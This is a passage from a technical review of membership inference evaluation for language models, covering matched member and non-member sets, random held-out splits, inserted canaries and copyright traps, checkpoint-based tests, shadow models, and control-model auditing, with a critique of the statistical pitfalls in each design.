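JSD(p_A, p_B) + (|μ_A − μ_B| + |σ_A − σ_B|) / σ_B,

where p_A and p_B are the token frequencies of the two sets, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of their dates. Texts without timestamps have only the first term. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

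JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2.

It is 0 if the two sets use every token equally often and 1 if they have no token in common.

The search starts from a random selection and runs for ten million steps. Each step proposes swapping a selected text for an unselected one. While the total length is more than 250 tokens off target, the algorithm accepts only swaps that bring it closer. After that, it accepts every swap that lowers the objective and keeps the length within the margin. It also accepts a swap that raises the objective by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), so the search can leave selections that no single swap can improve.

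The temperature T starts at 0.001 and shrinks slightly after each accepted swap. At the start, the search has a 37% chance of accepting a swap that raises the objective by 0.001. After about 140,000 accepted swaps, T has halved and the chance is 14%.

A JSD value is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even two samples from one source use different rare words. For OLMo-Detect's Java files, the JSD between members and non-members is 0.30, compared with 0.16 for Python. The small Java sample, only 22,000 tokens per side, can explain the higher value. Splitting the Java non-members in half gives a JSD of 0.40 between the halves, and when Shi and colleagues cut the Python sets to the size of the Java sets, the Python JSD rose to 0.36. Evaluators who report JSD should therefore also report its value for two random samples of the same size from one source.

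On the finished sets, the word-count classifier stays within 0.02 of chance. The non-members share an average of 5.31% of their 13-word sequences with the training data. Code has the highest average of any kind of text, at 9.31%.

### Results on the matched sets

Shi and colleagues tested 15 attacks that need no labels and three that do, on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The 15 that need no labels had an average AUC of only 0.58.

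Zlib scores highest among them at 0.68, narrowly ahead of DC-PDD at 0.67. DC-PDD compares the model's token probabilities with how common each token is in ordinary text. On pre-training text alone, DC-PDD leads with 0.61 and zlib has 0.59. Zlib is first overall because of its results on the later training stages, which contain mathematics problems on which every good attack does well.

The following table gives results by kind of text. The last column averages the eight attacks with an overall AUC of at least 0.60. Choosing the attacks by their results on the same data makes these averages slightly too high.

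| Text | Texts per side | Blind AUC | Average AUC of the better attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 150 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Academic papers | 268 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Mathematical web pages | 151 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Code | 156 | 0.50 | 0.59 (Python), 0.64 (Java) |
| Stack Exchange | 430 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 1,040 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Instructions and chats | 164–225 | 0.51 | 0.59–0.62 |
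| Chats with preferred answers | 110–113 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics problems with worked examples | 290 | 0.51 | 0.90 (GSM8K), 0.74 (MATH) |

Curated mathematics (problems that people wrote or collected for a dataset) is much easier to detect than anything else. Mathematical web pages score 0.57, so mathematical content alone doesn't explain the difference. The curated problems also account for most of the apparent difference between training stages. The better attacks average 0.58 on pre-training text and 0.75 on mid-training text, but removing these problems changes the averages to 0.57 and 0.61.

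Shi and colleagues rejected repetition as an explanation because the MATH problems are easier to detect than the member web pages, even though the average MATH problem occurs only 1.5 times in the training data and the average member web page occurs nine times. But these counts probably understate how often the model trained on the mathematics. The GSM8K problems with worked examples have a count of 1.25, but OLMo 2's developers had also used the GSM8K training questions without the examples during mid-training, where the count is six. The mid-training data also includes material from MetaMath, a collection of rewritten GSM8K and MATH training questions, which exact counts don't include. The high AUCs may therefore partly reflect training on many versions of a problem.

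The result also holds for OLMo 3, where the five best attacks have AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 on the same GSM8K problems. On web pages and mathematical web pages, three models from other developers scored within 0.04 of OLMo 2 models of similar size.

Attacks that learn from labelled examples did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. CAMIA classifies texts by how their token losses change from beginning to end. When Shi and colleagues trained its labelled version on the eight kinds of text other than the one being tested, its AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.61, below the score of the version without labels. MIA-Tuner's AUC fell from 0.55 to 0.49. An auditor of a closed model rarely has confirmed members of any kind, let alone of the kind in dispute.

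### Distorted levels and distorted rankings

Shi and colleagues built a deliberately mismatched version of OLMo-Detect by replacing the matched members with random ones, controlling only the number of texts and their total length. This version covers seven of the nine kinds of text. It leaves out the two sets of mathematics problems because random members there were already so similar to the non-members that using them would not have created a shift.

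They compared 14 attacks on seven kinds of text, which makes 98 comparisons. The AUC rose significantly in 43 of them and fell significantly in 20. At their 95% confidence level, chance alone would produce about five significant changes. Every attack changed significantly on at least three kinds of text. The largest change for each attack ranged from 0.09 to 0.42 and averaged 0.22.

A mismatch between the two sets raises an attack's AUC when it makes the members look more familiar by that attack's measure, and lowers it when it makes them look less familiar. The same texts can therefore raise one attack's AUC and lower another's. On the mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss by 0.29 and lowered that of zlib by 0.31. On academic papers, it raised the AUC of CAMIA by 0.28 and lowered that of an attack called EMMIA by 0.17, but on the mathematical pages EMMIA's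 AUC rose by 0.42, the largest change of all.

The loss and zlib scores can move in opposite directions if the random members are more repetitive than the non-members. Suppose a typical member has a loss of 1.6 and compresses to 600 bytes, and a typical non-member has a loss of 2.0 and compresses to 1,000 bytes. The plain loss ranks the member higher. The zlib score is −1.6/600 = −0.0027 for the member and −2.0/1,000 = −0.0020 for the non-member, so it ranks the member lower. In this example, the correction for repetitiveness is larger than the advantage it is meant to remove. Shi and colleagues do not say whether this happened on the mathematical pages, but a shift in repetitiveness would be enough to cause it.

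The distortion therefore affects comparisons between attacks as well as their individual scores. A post-hoc set that inflates every AUC could reliably show which attack is better only if the shift helped all attacks equally. On the mismatched mathematical pages, the gap between the plain loss and zlib moves by 0.60 in favour of the loss, whereas on the matched sets as a whole zlib is ahead by 0.03. A new attack can beat its predecessors on a mismatched set because it responds more strongly to the mismatch. When the mismatch deflates scores, an evaluator who sees an AUC near or below 0.5 may wrongly conclude that a model leaks nothing.

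RECALL, the attack that puts known non-members in front of a text, scores below chance even without a shift. Its AUC is 0.10 on the matched GSM8K problems, 0.09 on those with worked examples, and 0.45 on MATH. Shi and colleagues explain that GSM8K problems have such a rigid format that the prefix serves as a demonstration and improves the predictions for members instead of disrupting them.

A demonstration should help with non-members too, so this doesn't fully explain why members score lowest. The ratio in RECALL's score may explain the rest. If the prefix lowers every text's loss by 0.2, a member's loss might fall from 0.5 to 0.3, a ratio of 0.60, while a non-member's falls from 0.8 to 0.6, a ratio of 0.75, so RECALL gives the non-member the higher score. An AUC of 0.10 is strong evidence of a difference between members and non-members, since reversing the score would give 0.90. But an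 auditor without labelled texts of the same kind would not know to reverse it.

### What matching leaves open

OLMo-Detect applies its overlap filter only to non-members, because a member's wording occurs in the training data by definition and the filter would discard every member. A non-member therefore shares little text with any training document, while a member may share most of its sentences with dozens of other documents. Part of the AUC can then come from the model having trained on related texts rather than on the exact text being tested.

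Matching word frequencies does not remove this difference, because a stock phrase and an original sentence can use the same words in a different order. The stock phrase is also easier for any model to predict. An evaluator could reduce the imbalance by measuring each member's overlap with the rest of the training data and having the annealing search match this overlap as it matches dates. Infini-gram returns the number of times a sequence occurs, so the evaluator would subtract the occurrences that come from the member itself, including repeated passes over it, and treat the sequence as shared only if some remain.

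A control model would show how much of a result comes from differences between the texts. For GSM8K, one candidate is OLMo 2 before mid-training, when its developers had not yet deliberately added those problems to the training data. If the attacks already separated the two sets on that model, the cause would have to be either a difference between the texts or copies of the problems on the web.

Other differences may also have survived the matching. Shi and colleagues say their three criteria (quality, date and wording) are not exhaustive, but each additional criterion makes the search harder and leaves fewer usable texts. The date criterion matches only the mean and the spread, so one set could come mostly from two separate periods and the other from the years between. The length criterion matches only the total, so one set could contain a few very long texts and many short ones while the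 other contains texts of equal length. This matters for zlib, whose score depends on length.

Processing can also introduce differences between members and non-members. For the chats with preferred answers, the developers had generated the members' answers, and Shi and colleagues used the same procedure to generate new ones for the non-members. The better attacks average exactly 0.50 on these chats, so any difference did not help them, but it could help attacks in other evaluations that generate answers this way.

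The blind check is less conclusive when the sets are small. With 113 texts per side, random guessing would give an AUC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of samples. For Java, with 56 texts per side, the range is 0.39 to 0.61, and the better attacks average 0.64, which is only just above it. The GSM8K set has 1,040 texts per side and a range of 0.47 to 0.53, so its AUC of 0.88 is far too high to be due to chance.

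Matching also determines which texts the results describe. No held-out arXiv papers passed the overlap filter, perhaps because copies of them occur elsewhere in the training data, and neither did any texts from a collection of mathematical proofs and code. Shi and colleagues left out Wikipedia because they found no non-members from the same source, and a set of instruction data because they couldn't match the lengths. Where matching succeeded, the non-members are texts with unusually little overlap, and the members are training texts selected to resemble them. The web pages also come from the very bottom of the quality range that the developers accepted. The AUC of 0.62 on these pages comes from a fairer comparison than MIMIR's strict filter provides, but it may not hold for a typical page in the training data. OLMo-Detect also gives an auditor no direct evidence about Wikipedia articles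 or arXiv papers.

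## Designs in which chance decides what is a member

Matching removes only the differences that an evaluator thinks to measure. If chance decides which texts a model trains on, no feature of the texts, even one that nobody has noticed, can predict membership except by luck. But someone has to make the random choice before or during training. An outsider can therefore use most of these designs only on models whose developers made such a choice, whether or not they meant it for this purpose.

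### Held-out random splits

The simplest design needs a single training run, which the developer would do anyway. The developer shuffles the corpus, sets a small part aside and trains on the rest. An evaluator later draws members from the training part and non-members from the part set aside. Developers often hold out text this way to measure how well a model predicts new documents. Meeus and colleagues list Pythia, GPT-Neo, OLMo and CroissantLLM (a French and English model) among the models with a public split.

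The random choice has to come after all other processing. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using deduplication as an example. Suppose a corpus contains two near-copies of a rare document, and the developer deduplicates only the training split. If both copies land in that split, one is removed, but if both land in the held-out split, they remain. The two splits then differ in how many near-copies they contain. Removing held-out texts that resemble training texts, as MIMIR does, leaves the pair in the held-out split untouched and introduces another distribution shift. Deduplicating the whole corpus before splitting it avoids the problem, but nobody can do this once the model has been trained.

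Filtering causes the same problem with DataComp-LM, a project that supplies large pools of web text for experiments on selecting training data. Its smaller pools are random samples of a larger one, so training on a small pool leaves many comparable pages unused. But researchers filter the pool before training, so the unused pages, like OLMo 2's leftovers, include many that the filter would reject. The evaluator must run the same filter, with the same threshold, on the non-members. Deduplication is harder to repeat because whether a page is kept depends on which other pages were in the pool.

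Meeus and colleagues ran eleven attacks on the deduplicated version of Pythia-6.9B, using texts from six parts of the Pile. They used MIMIR's mildly filtered split and left out GitHub. The 66 AUCs ranged from 0.468 to 0.539, and the five newest attacks did no better than the older ones. Attacks on whole arXiv papers also performed close to chance.

The conclusion that no attack does significantly better than guessing is slightly too strong. The reference-model score, with LLaMA-2 as the reference, was above 0.5 on all six sources and averaged 0.524. The reported standard error is 0.013 per source, although the stated 500 texts per side would give 0.018. With either figure, the average across sources is at least three of its own standard errors above chance. This small excess could come from training or from a shift left by the filter, and it is useless for judging a single text.

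The labels may also be slightly inaccurate. If the members came from the original training split, deduplication removed some of them before this version of Pythia was trained, so the model saw only a near-copy of each.

### Inserting random sequences before training

A developer can also add texts to the corpus for the purpose of testing. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect or generate many texts from one source.
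2. Decide at random which ones to insert, and how many times each.
3. Train the model on the corpus with the insertions.
4. Compare the scores of the inserted texts with those of the texts left out.

Security researchers use the term canary for a text deliberately planted in training data. Early canaries were strings of random digits, which researchers added to the training data of small models to measure memorization. A later version, the copyright trap, is a sequence that an author could hide in a web page to detect whether a developer had trained on it. Meeus and colleagues put traps into the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They generated the traps with LLaMA-2 7B, so they could produce any number of non-members in the same way.

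The table compares six attacks on these traps, with 500 members and 500 non-members for each number of copies. The second column gives each attack's average over the six Pile sources.

| Attack | Pile, Pythia-6.9B | Traps, 10 copies | Traps, 100 copies | Traps, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.510 | 0.509 | 0.538 | 0.592 |
| Zlib | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.537 | 0.569 |
| Reference model | 0.524 | 0.542 | 0.617 | 0.704 |
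| Altered neighbours | 0.506 | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.566 |
| Min-K% | 0.516 | 0.509 | 0.547 | 0.626 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.512 | 0.514 | 0.531 | 0.599 |

A real membership signal should grow as the model trains on a text more often, so varying the number of copies provides a check that an ordinary split lacks. All six attacks in the table pass this check. SaMIA, an attack that compares generated text with the original, fails it in the version that adds zlib, with an AUC of 0.578 at 10 copies, 0.464 at 100 and 0.538 at 1,000. The AUC at 10 copies is four standard errors above chance and would look like a success if it were the only result.

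Traps should be easier to detect than ordinary text. They are repeated many times, and their wording is deliberately improbable, so the model has more to learn from them and other documents in the corpus are unlikely to contain parts of them. The reference-model score also has an advantage it would rarely have elsewhere, because the reference model generated the traps and so gives an almost exact measure of how improbable each should be. Attacks that rely on a text's meaning may do worse, because traps are close to nonsense. Attacks may therefore rank differently on news stories or novels than they do on traps.

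*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) avoided much of this artificiality by inserting more natural material: passages from books and Wikipedia, court cases, chat dialogues, benchmark questions and biographies made from templates. The Hubble models are open, have 1 or 8 billion parameters, and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (smaller datasets used fewer levels). They first removed 7,540 documents that already matched an inserted text, so that the counts would be right. The insertions make up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and the models' general abilities did not suffer.

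The Wikipedia passages describe events that happened after the corpus was collected. This would be a confound in a post-hoc set, but here the inserted texts and the texts left out are equally recent, so their dates can't be used to tell members from non-members.

Each main model with insertions has a standard model of the same size, trained on the same corpus without the insertions, that can serve as a control. If an attack separates the two groups of texts on a standard model, the cause must be chance or a fault in the assignment.

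On the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the attacks separated members from non-members better as the number of copies rose. At the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the texts less than models trained on 100 billion, so copy counts are not directly comparable between corpora of different sizes. Timing also mattered in six 1-billion-parameter models that Wei and colleagues trained with the insertions confined to one part of training. The final model had not memorized the texts when all the copies came in the first quarter, and it memorized more when they came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

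Even natural insertions differ from ordinary training text. Developers fill fixed-length training sequences by joining documents end to end, which cuts many documents in two. Wei and colleagues placed each insertion between two documents and made sure that no insertion was cut. They also removed matching documents from the corpus, whereas a real news story may have similar versions across the web. Scores for inserted texts are therefore probably somewhat higher than an auditor would see on comparable ordinary texts with the same number of copies.

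### Checkpoints and texts the model has not reached

Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, along with the order of the training data. If the order is random, the texts before a checkpoint and the texts after it come from the same distribution. The evaluator tests the checkpoint, using the earlier texts as members and the later texts as non-members. This requires no additional training, and the developer does not have to hold out any data.

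Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the Pythia models, whose developers had packed documents into fixed-length training sequences and shuffled the sequences. Four kinds of blind classifier, based on word counts, TF-IDF, word vectors and BERT, had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on 1,000 member and 1,000 non-member test texts. These results show no sign of a shift between the two groups, as expected after random shuffling.

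They then tested six attacks on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All 30 AUCs were between 0.487 and 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013. The highest TPR at a 1% FPR was 2.5%, achieved on the smallest model by MoPe, an attack that slightly perturbs the model's weights. On the largest model, MoPe's TPR fell to 0.6%.

Shuffling packed sequences can split a long document between members and non-members. A sequence in Pythia holds about 2,000 tokens, so a novel fills dozens of them. Once the model has trained on 95% of the sequences, a "non-member" page of the novel comes from a book it has mostly trained on. This makes membership harder to detect, and a blind baseline cannot reveal the problem. An evaluator could avoid it by using only documents, members and non-members alike, that lie entirely on one side of the checkpoint, and by keeping the two sets similar in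 length.

A greater danger is that training continues into a second pass over the data, when every text has already appeared once. The deduplicated Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps, or about one and a half passes. Wang and colleagues tested them at step 97,000, shortly before the first pass ended. Of the roughly 46,000 remaining steps, at most about 5,000 contain new text.

The paper's main text describes the sampling as uniform before and after the step. The paper uses a checkpoint chosen so that the model had seen every text equally often, which suggests that the checkpoint comes from the end of the first pass. If it does not, about nine in ten of the non-members were really members, and the AUCs would be near 0.5 however effective the attacks were. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should first check which pass the checkpoint comes from.

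The same question arises for OLMoMIA, a benchmark from Kim, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*. It uses checkpoints of OLMo-7B at 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000 steps. The members are texts from the first 100,000 steps, and the non-members are texts introduced between steps 400,000 and 500,000. But one pass over the training data takes just over 450,000 steps, so nearly half of the non-member window belongs to the second pass.

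How much this matters depends on whether Kim and colleagues excluded texts that had appeared before. If they did not, and if the second pass used a new random order, about 11% of the non-members were already members at the first checkpoint and about 44% at the last. A share f of mislabelled non-members turns a true AUC of A into

0.5 + (1 − f)(A − 0.5),

so an attack with a true AUC of 0.70 would score 0.61 at the last checkpoint. If the second pass repeated the first order, nearly half the non-member labels would be wrong at every checkpoint.

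OLMoMIA also has versions that deliberately undo the randomization. Kim and colleagues converted the texts to embeddings and sorted members and non-members into 50 clusters each. They built an "easy" version from the member and non-member clusters that were furthest apart, and a "hard" version from the two that were most similar. Members and non-members in the easy version differ in subject or style, so a blind baseline should do very well on it. Only the "random" version still assigns membership by chance, as the membership game requires.

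Kim and colleagues correctly argue that real evaluations involve member and non-member sets with varying degrees of similarity, but that doesn't make a score on dissimilar sets a measure of membership. Their attack starts with rough membership scores and improves them over several rounds, based on how well each text separates the others when used as a RECALL prefix. This procedure could sort two topics into two groups without detecting any trace of training. They report that the attack does best when the two sets have clearly separable distributions, and that all methods struggle when the distributions are nearly identical. One would expect the same pattern from attacks that mostly detect differences between the texts.

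Because chance decides which texts come late in this design, recency does not create a false signal, but it does change what the AUC measures. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from later training batches were more often correctly identified as members. Members drawn from just before the checkpoint should therefore give a higher AUC than members drawn from the whole run. At OLMoMIA's last checkpoint, the model was trained on the members at least 300,000 steps earlier, so the test mostly measures what the model retains after a long time.

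A checkpoint from partway through training may also differ from the finished model because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end. Hayes and colleagues trained a model of 140 million parameters for one pass, and their attack on it reached an AUC of 0.683. In a run planned for ten passes, the AUC after the first pass was 0.573. They attribute the difference to the learning rates. The design also fails if the developer changes the mix of data during training, as in OLMo 2's mid-training, because the texts used before and after the change come from different distributions.

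### Many shadow models

In a shadow-model study, each text is a member for some models and a non-member for others, so the text's own difficulty cancels out. Hayes and colleagues ran the largest such study so far, published as *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, to find out whether weak results come from the design of the attacks or from a fundamental limit. They fixed a pool of 2N texts from C4, a public collection of web pages, and trained each model on a random half of it. For each target, they ran LiRA with 128 shadow models, which they call reference models.

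The GPT-2-style models were trained for one pass, with 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is the Chinchilla rule, which gives roughly the best model for a fixed amount of computation.

| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at every size, since the data grew in proportion to the model. They don't have a firm explanation for the drop at 489 million. When they kept the data fixed at 8.3 million texts and repeated the experiment 16 times, the TPR rose steadily with model size. The jumps in the table may therefore reflect the details of particular training runs more than model size.

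Repeating texts in training helped the attack more reliably. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over the training data. When the same model was trained twice on each of half as many texts, the AUC was 0.744, although the number of training tokens was unchanged. For the 140-million-parameter model, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

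Verdicts on individual texts were unstable even when the attack did better than chance on average. For many members, the probability of a correct verdict was close to one half and varied a lot with the random seed that set the data order. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores on the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Hayes and colleagues could not make the model reproduce any of them. Even for the easiest member to extract, an adversary would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

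The design supports a strong conclusion about how much a text's presence changes the loss under one training recipe, measured against the normal variation between models. It takes a great deal of compute, since each target requires 128 further training runs. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models in all, the largest with about a billion parameters. The attacker also knows the recipe and the pool of texts, unlike an outside auditor of a commercial model, so 0.699 is weak evidence of what such an auditor could achieve.

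### Randomized fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets evaluators randomize membership on an ordinary research budget. The evaluator takes a released model, splits a small collection of texts at random and trains the model further on one half. Since each run is short, the evaluator can also train many copies, including each text in the training data for some copies and leaving it out for others. Meeus and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for comparing attacks, partly because the evaluator can vary how strongly the model memorizes by changing the size of the collection, the learning rate or the number of parameters updated.

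In the fine-tuning experiments on syndicated news, LiRA separated present from absent passages almost perfectly when there were no near-duplicates. As noted there, such results may not carry over to pretraining, where each text is a far smaller share of the data. Hubble's models memorized less as the same texts became a smaller share of the corpus, which supports this caution. The model also sees fine-tuning texts last, often in several passes, and both factors make members easier to detect.

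A high AUC after fine-tuning thus shows that an attack can find a strong trace, but not that pretraining leaves one. The result is more informative when the auditor cares about the fine-tuned model itself. For example, hospitals and law firms may adapt general models to small collections of sensitive documents, and developers often save their best text, such as news articles and textbooks, for the end of training.

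### Two explanations for scores near chance

The randomized tests of large pretrained models mostly give AUCs within a few hundredths of 0.5. This may be because a model retains little trace of a text that appeared once among hundreds of billions of tokens, or because the attacks are too crude to detect the trace.

The two are compatible, because an AUC depends on the size of the trace relative to the noise in the score. Suppose training on a text lowers its loss by 0.02, while losses differ between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With normal distributions, the plain loss has an AUC of Φ(0.02/(0.5√2)), or 0.51. Now suppose shadow models can be used to predict a text's loss with a standard deviation of error of 0.03. The AUC is then Φ(0.02/(0.03√2)), or 0.68, although the trace is the same size.

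Hayes and colleagues' results show that something like this happens in small models. On the 140-million-parameter model, increasing the number of shadow models from one to 8 raised the AUC by 13.3%, and increasing it from 8 to 64 raised the AUC by another 7.6%. Working back from a final value of about 0.68, the AUC with one shadow model was about 0.56. The target and its training were the same throughout, so the attack with one shadow model missed most of the detectable trace. This is the best evidence that a score near chance can result from a weak attack.

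The trace in Pythia may be weaker than the one in Hayes and colleagues' model, so their result doesn't show that Min-K% misses an equally strong trace in Pythia. Hayes and colleagues trained their 85-million-parameter model on 1.7 billion tokens. The smallest Pythia model, which is slightly smaller, had trained on more than 200 billion by the checkpoint that Wang and colleagues tested, so each text was less than a hundredth as large a share of its training data. Hubble's results suggest that the smaller share alone would weaken the trace considerably, and that much of what the model learned early would have faded. The trap results are consistent with this, since even the well-informed reference-model score was only 0.542 for traps that appeared ten times in 3 trillion tokens.

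Even with 128 shadow models, LiRA scored only 0.553 on the largest model in the study, under conditions that favour the attacker more than any real audit would. Hayes and colleagues treat LiRA's performance as an upper bound on what attacks that need less compute could achieve in the same setting. This bound is reasonable to expect, but it is not proven, because their version of LiRA reduces each text to a single number, its loss.

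Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, object to this reduction. A text of k tokens requires k − 1 predictions, and a model may have memorized only a few of them, such as a name or a telephone number. Averaging over the whole text then buries the trace. They score each token separately as

log(p(x | θ)/p(x)) + D(p(z) ‖ p(z | θ)),

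where p(x | θ) is the target model's probability for the actual token x, and p(x) is the average probability over reference models. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the target's probabilities for all possible tokens z differ from that average. On GPT-2 models fine-tuned on texts with personal information, the score of a whole text was only weakly related to the scores of its private tokens. The finding supports the view that common attacks waste information. But fine-tuning had left a strong trace in these models, so the result cannot show how much there is to find after pretraining.

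There is some direct evidence that a single exposure affects larger models. When Wei and colleagues inserted benchmark questions once into the 100-billion-token corpus, accuracy on those questions rose for three of the benchmarks (PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA). A small average improvement over many questions doesn't identify which ones the model saw, but it does show that a single exposure can leave a trace, at least in a corpus of that size. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found that attacks succeed when they combine the scores of many paragraphs, which supports the same conclusion if their sets were free of shift.

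Non-members that the model partly saw in training also lower scores in random splits and checkpoint tests, independently of both explanations. They can't fully explain the low scores, because the traps overlapped little with other text and were still hard to detect at ten copies.

A large model that saw an ordinary text once most likely retains a small trace of it, which current attacks fail to detect because the differences between texts are much larger. The near-chance results justify distrust of any confident verdict on such a text. They do not show that the model retained nothing, though a developer might like to claim this in a privacy dispute. They also provide little evidence about texts with hundreds of copies or texts that the model saw at the end of training.

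Nobody is likely to train 128 shadow models with 8 billion parameters to settle the matter, but Hubble allows a test that needs much less compute. For each text that Wei and colleagues inserted once, one can compare the loss under the model that trained on it with the loss under the standard model, which trained on almost identical data without it. The standard model is about as good a reference as anyone could build. If the difference between the two losses failed to separate single insertions from texts left out, that would be good evidence that the trace is too small. If it clearly separated them, that would mean the attacks were at fault.

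## What can be inferred when membership was not randomized

An outside auditor usually has a released model and a set of suspect texts but cannot repeat the training. To find out whether training on those texts changed their scores, the auditor has to estimate what the scores would have been if the developer had left the texts out. Without random assignment, every such estimate depends on an assumption, but the auditor can often test at least part of it.

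### A control model

A control model trained on neither the suspect texts nor the comparison texts, so any gap it shows between the two sets comes from something other than training on them. Let L(A; M) be the average log-probability per token that model M gives to the texts in set A. The auditor calculates

[L(suspects; target) − L(comparisons; target)] − [L(suspects; control) − L(comparisons; control)].

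The gap between the average scores of the suspect and comparison texts under the target model includes both the effect of training and any difference in how easy the two sets are to predict. The gap under the control model includes only the difference in ease. Suppose the averages are −2.10 and −2.40 under the target and −2.35 and −2.60 under the control. The target's gap is 0.30 and the control's is 0.25, so the estimated effect of training is 0.05. This difference of differences is valid if the target would have shown the same gap as the control without training on the suspect texts.

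In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of control matters. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with the official data in the official order, except that they swapped in one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by a coin flip. The official run was therefore a nearly perfect control.

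The table covers the 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents in which the chosen document went into training once. The score is the target's log-probability minus the control's. The last column gives the number of matched pairs an auditor would need for an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% significance level.

| Control | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| none (plain loss) | 0.519 | not reported |
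| checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 87 |
| official run with the data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| official run with the data in the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

These results help to settle whether membership inference is weak because a single exposure leaves too small a trace or because the attacks are too crude. In this model the trace was large enough to give an AUC of 0.767, but almost none of it showed in the plain loss. The exposure came late, in mid-training, so the trace was fresher than one from early pretraining. Even with the best control, a single threshold for all sources detected only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

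An outsider can download the earlier checkpoint but can rarely reproduce the exact data behind the two better controls. In practice, the control will be some other developer's model, and it can differ from the target in several ways that produce a false excess:

- **Data period.** Suppose the suspect texts are older than the target's cutoff and the comparison texts are newer. A control with later training data finds the newer texts easier than the target does, so its gap is too small. A control whose data ends before the suspect texts were written also shows too small a gap, because both sets are new to it. Either mistake makes the suspect texts look like members.
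- **Tokenizer.** Averages per token are not comparable if the two models divide text differently. Log-probability per byte puts them in the same unit.
- **Capability.** A stronger model usually improves most on hard texts. If the target's loss is 10% below the control's on every text, it is 0.30 lower where the control's loss is 3.0 and 0.20 lower where it is 2.0. Harder suspect texts would then show an excess of 0.10, more than four times the 0.022 that Banaei and colleagues measured for one exposure.
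- **Post-training.** A chat model needs a control that went through similar post-training. When Banaei and colleagues applied the official recipe to both of their models, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell to 0.697.

A control can match on all of these and still mislead, because the target may have trained on more texts that resemble the suspect texts. ArXiv papers made up 60.8 million of the 67.3 million tokens that Banaei and colleagues inserted. Uninserted arXiv papers gained 0.0421 in log-probability per token relative to the control, and inserting a particular paper added only 0.0232 more. Uninserted Stack Exchange posts gained 0.0066. An auditor who compared these two uninserted groups would find an excess of about 0.036 for the arXiv papers and might mistake it for evidence of membership. Even with a perfect control, the comparison texts have to come from the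 same source as the suspect texts.

The auditor can check for such problems with a placebo test, which repeats the calculation on texts that resemble the suspects but are known to be absent from the target's training data. The excess on these texts should be zero. Using several controls also helps, because a gap that varies widely between them is a poor guide to the target's gap. Agreement between controls is weaker evidence that they are a good guide. The two official runs differed by only 0.0001 on average on texts that neither had seen, yet the inserted papers raised the scores of other papers by 0.0421.

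The control's own AUC can also reveal a confound. In one part of the experiment, the inserted papers were LaTeX source and their partners were text extracted from PDFs. The control separated them with an AUC of 0.84 without having trained on either set, so Banaei and colleagues did not interpret the target's result as evidence of membership. When they scored both sets in the same format, the control's AUC fell to 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF text.

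*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* shows what a loosely matched control can support. Tabular foundation models fill in a column of a table after processing some completed rows. The study trained a classifier to recognize tables from a model's training data using features of the model's responses. The classifier had an AUC of 0.994 for SAP-RPT-1-OSS, while the same procedure and tables gave 0.689 for the control, TabPFN-2.5. For TabDPT, the AUC was 0.695, compared with 0.611 for the control.

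The difference for SAP-RPT-1-OSS is large enough to be convincing evidence that its training data had some effect. But SAP-RPT-1-OSS was trained on real tables and the control only on artificial ones, so part of the difference may come from training on real tables in general. The study also measures leakage by subtracting the control's AUC from the target's, which has the same flaw as subtracting a blind baseline. In a version of the audit without known members, the target scored 0.652 and the control 0.442. The "excess" of 0.210 is larger than the 0.152 by which the target exceeded chance.

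### Texts on either side of the cutoff

Regression discontinuity is a method from economics for when a cutoff, rather than chance, determines who receives a treatment. People just below an income limit for a benefit resemble those just above it, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the benefit. For a language model, the cutoff is the date the developer collected the data.

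The full method fits one trend to the scores of texts from before the cutoff and another to the scores of texts from after it, then measures the jump between the two trends at the cutoff. It assumes that, without training, scores would have changed smoothly through that date. Comparing the average score for the month before the cutoff with the average for the month after is simpler, but the difference includes the trend. If scores drift by 0.02 a month, the two averages will differ by about 0.02 even if training had no effect.

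The comparison of arXiv papers from February and March 2023 was of this simpler kind. When Meeus and colleagues ran it on OpenLLaMA, a model trained on RedPajama, the attacks and the word-count classifier both scored close to chance, with the classifier reaching an AUC of 0.534.

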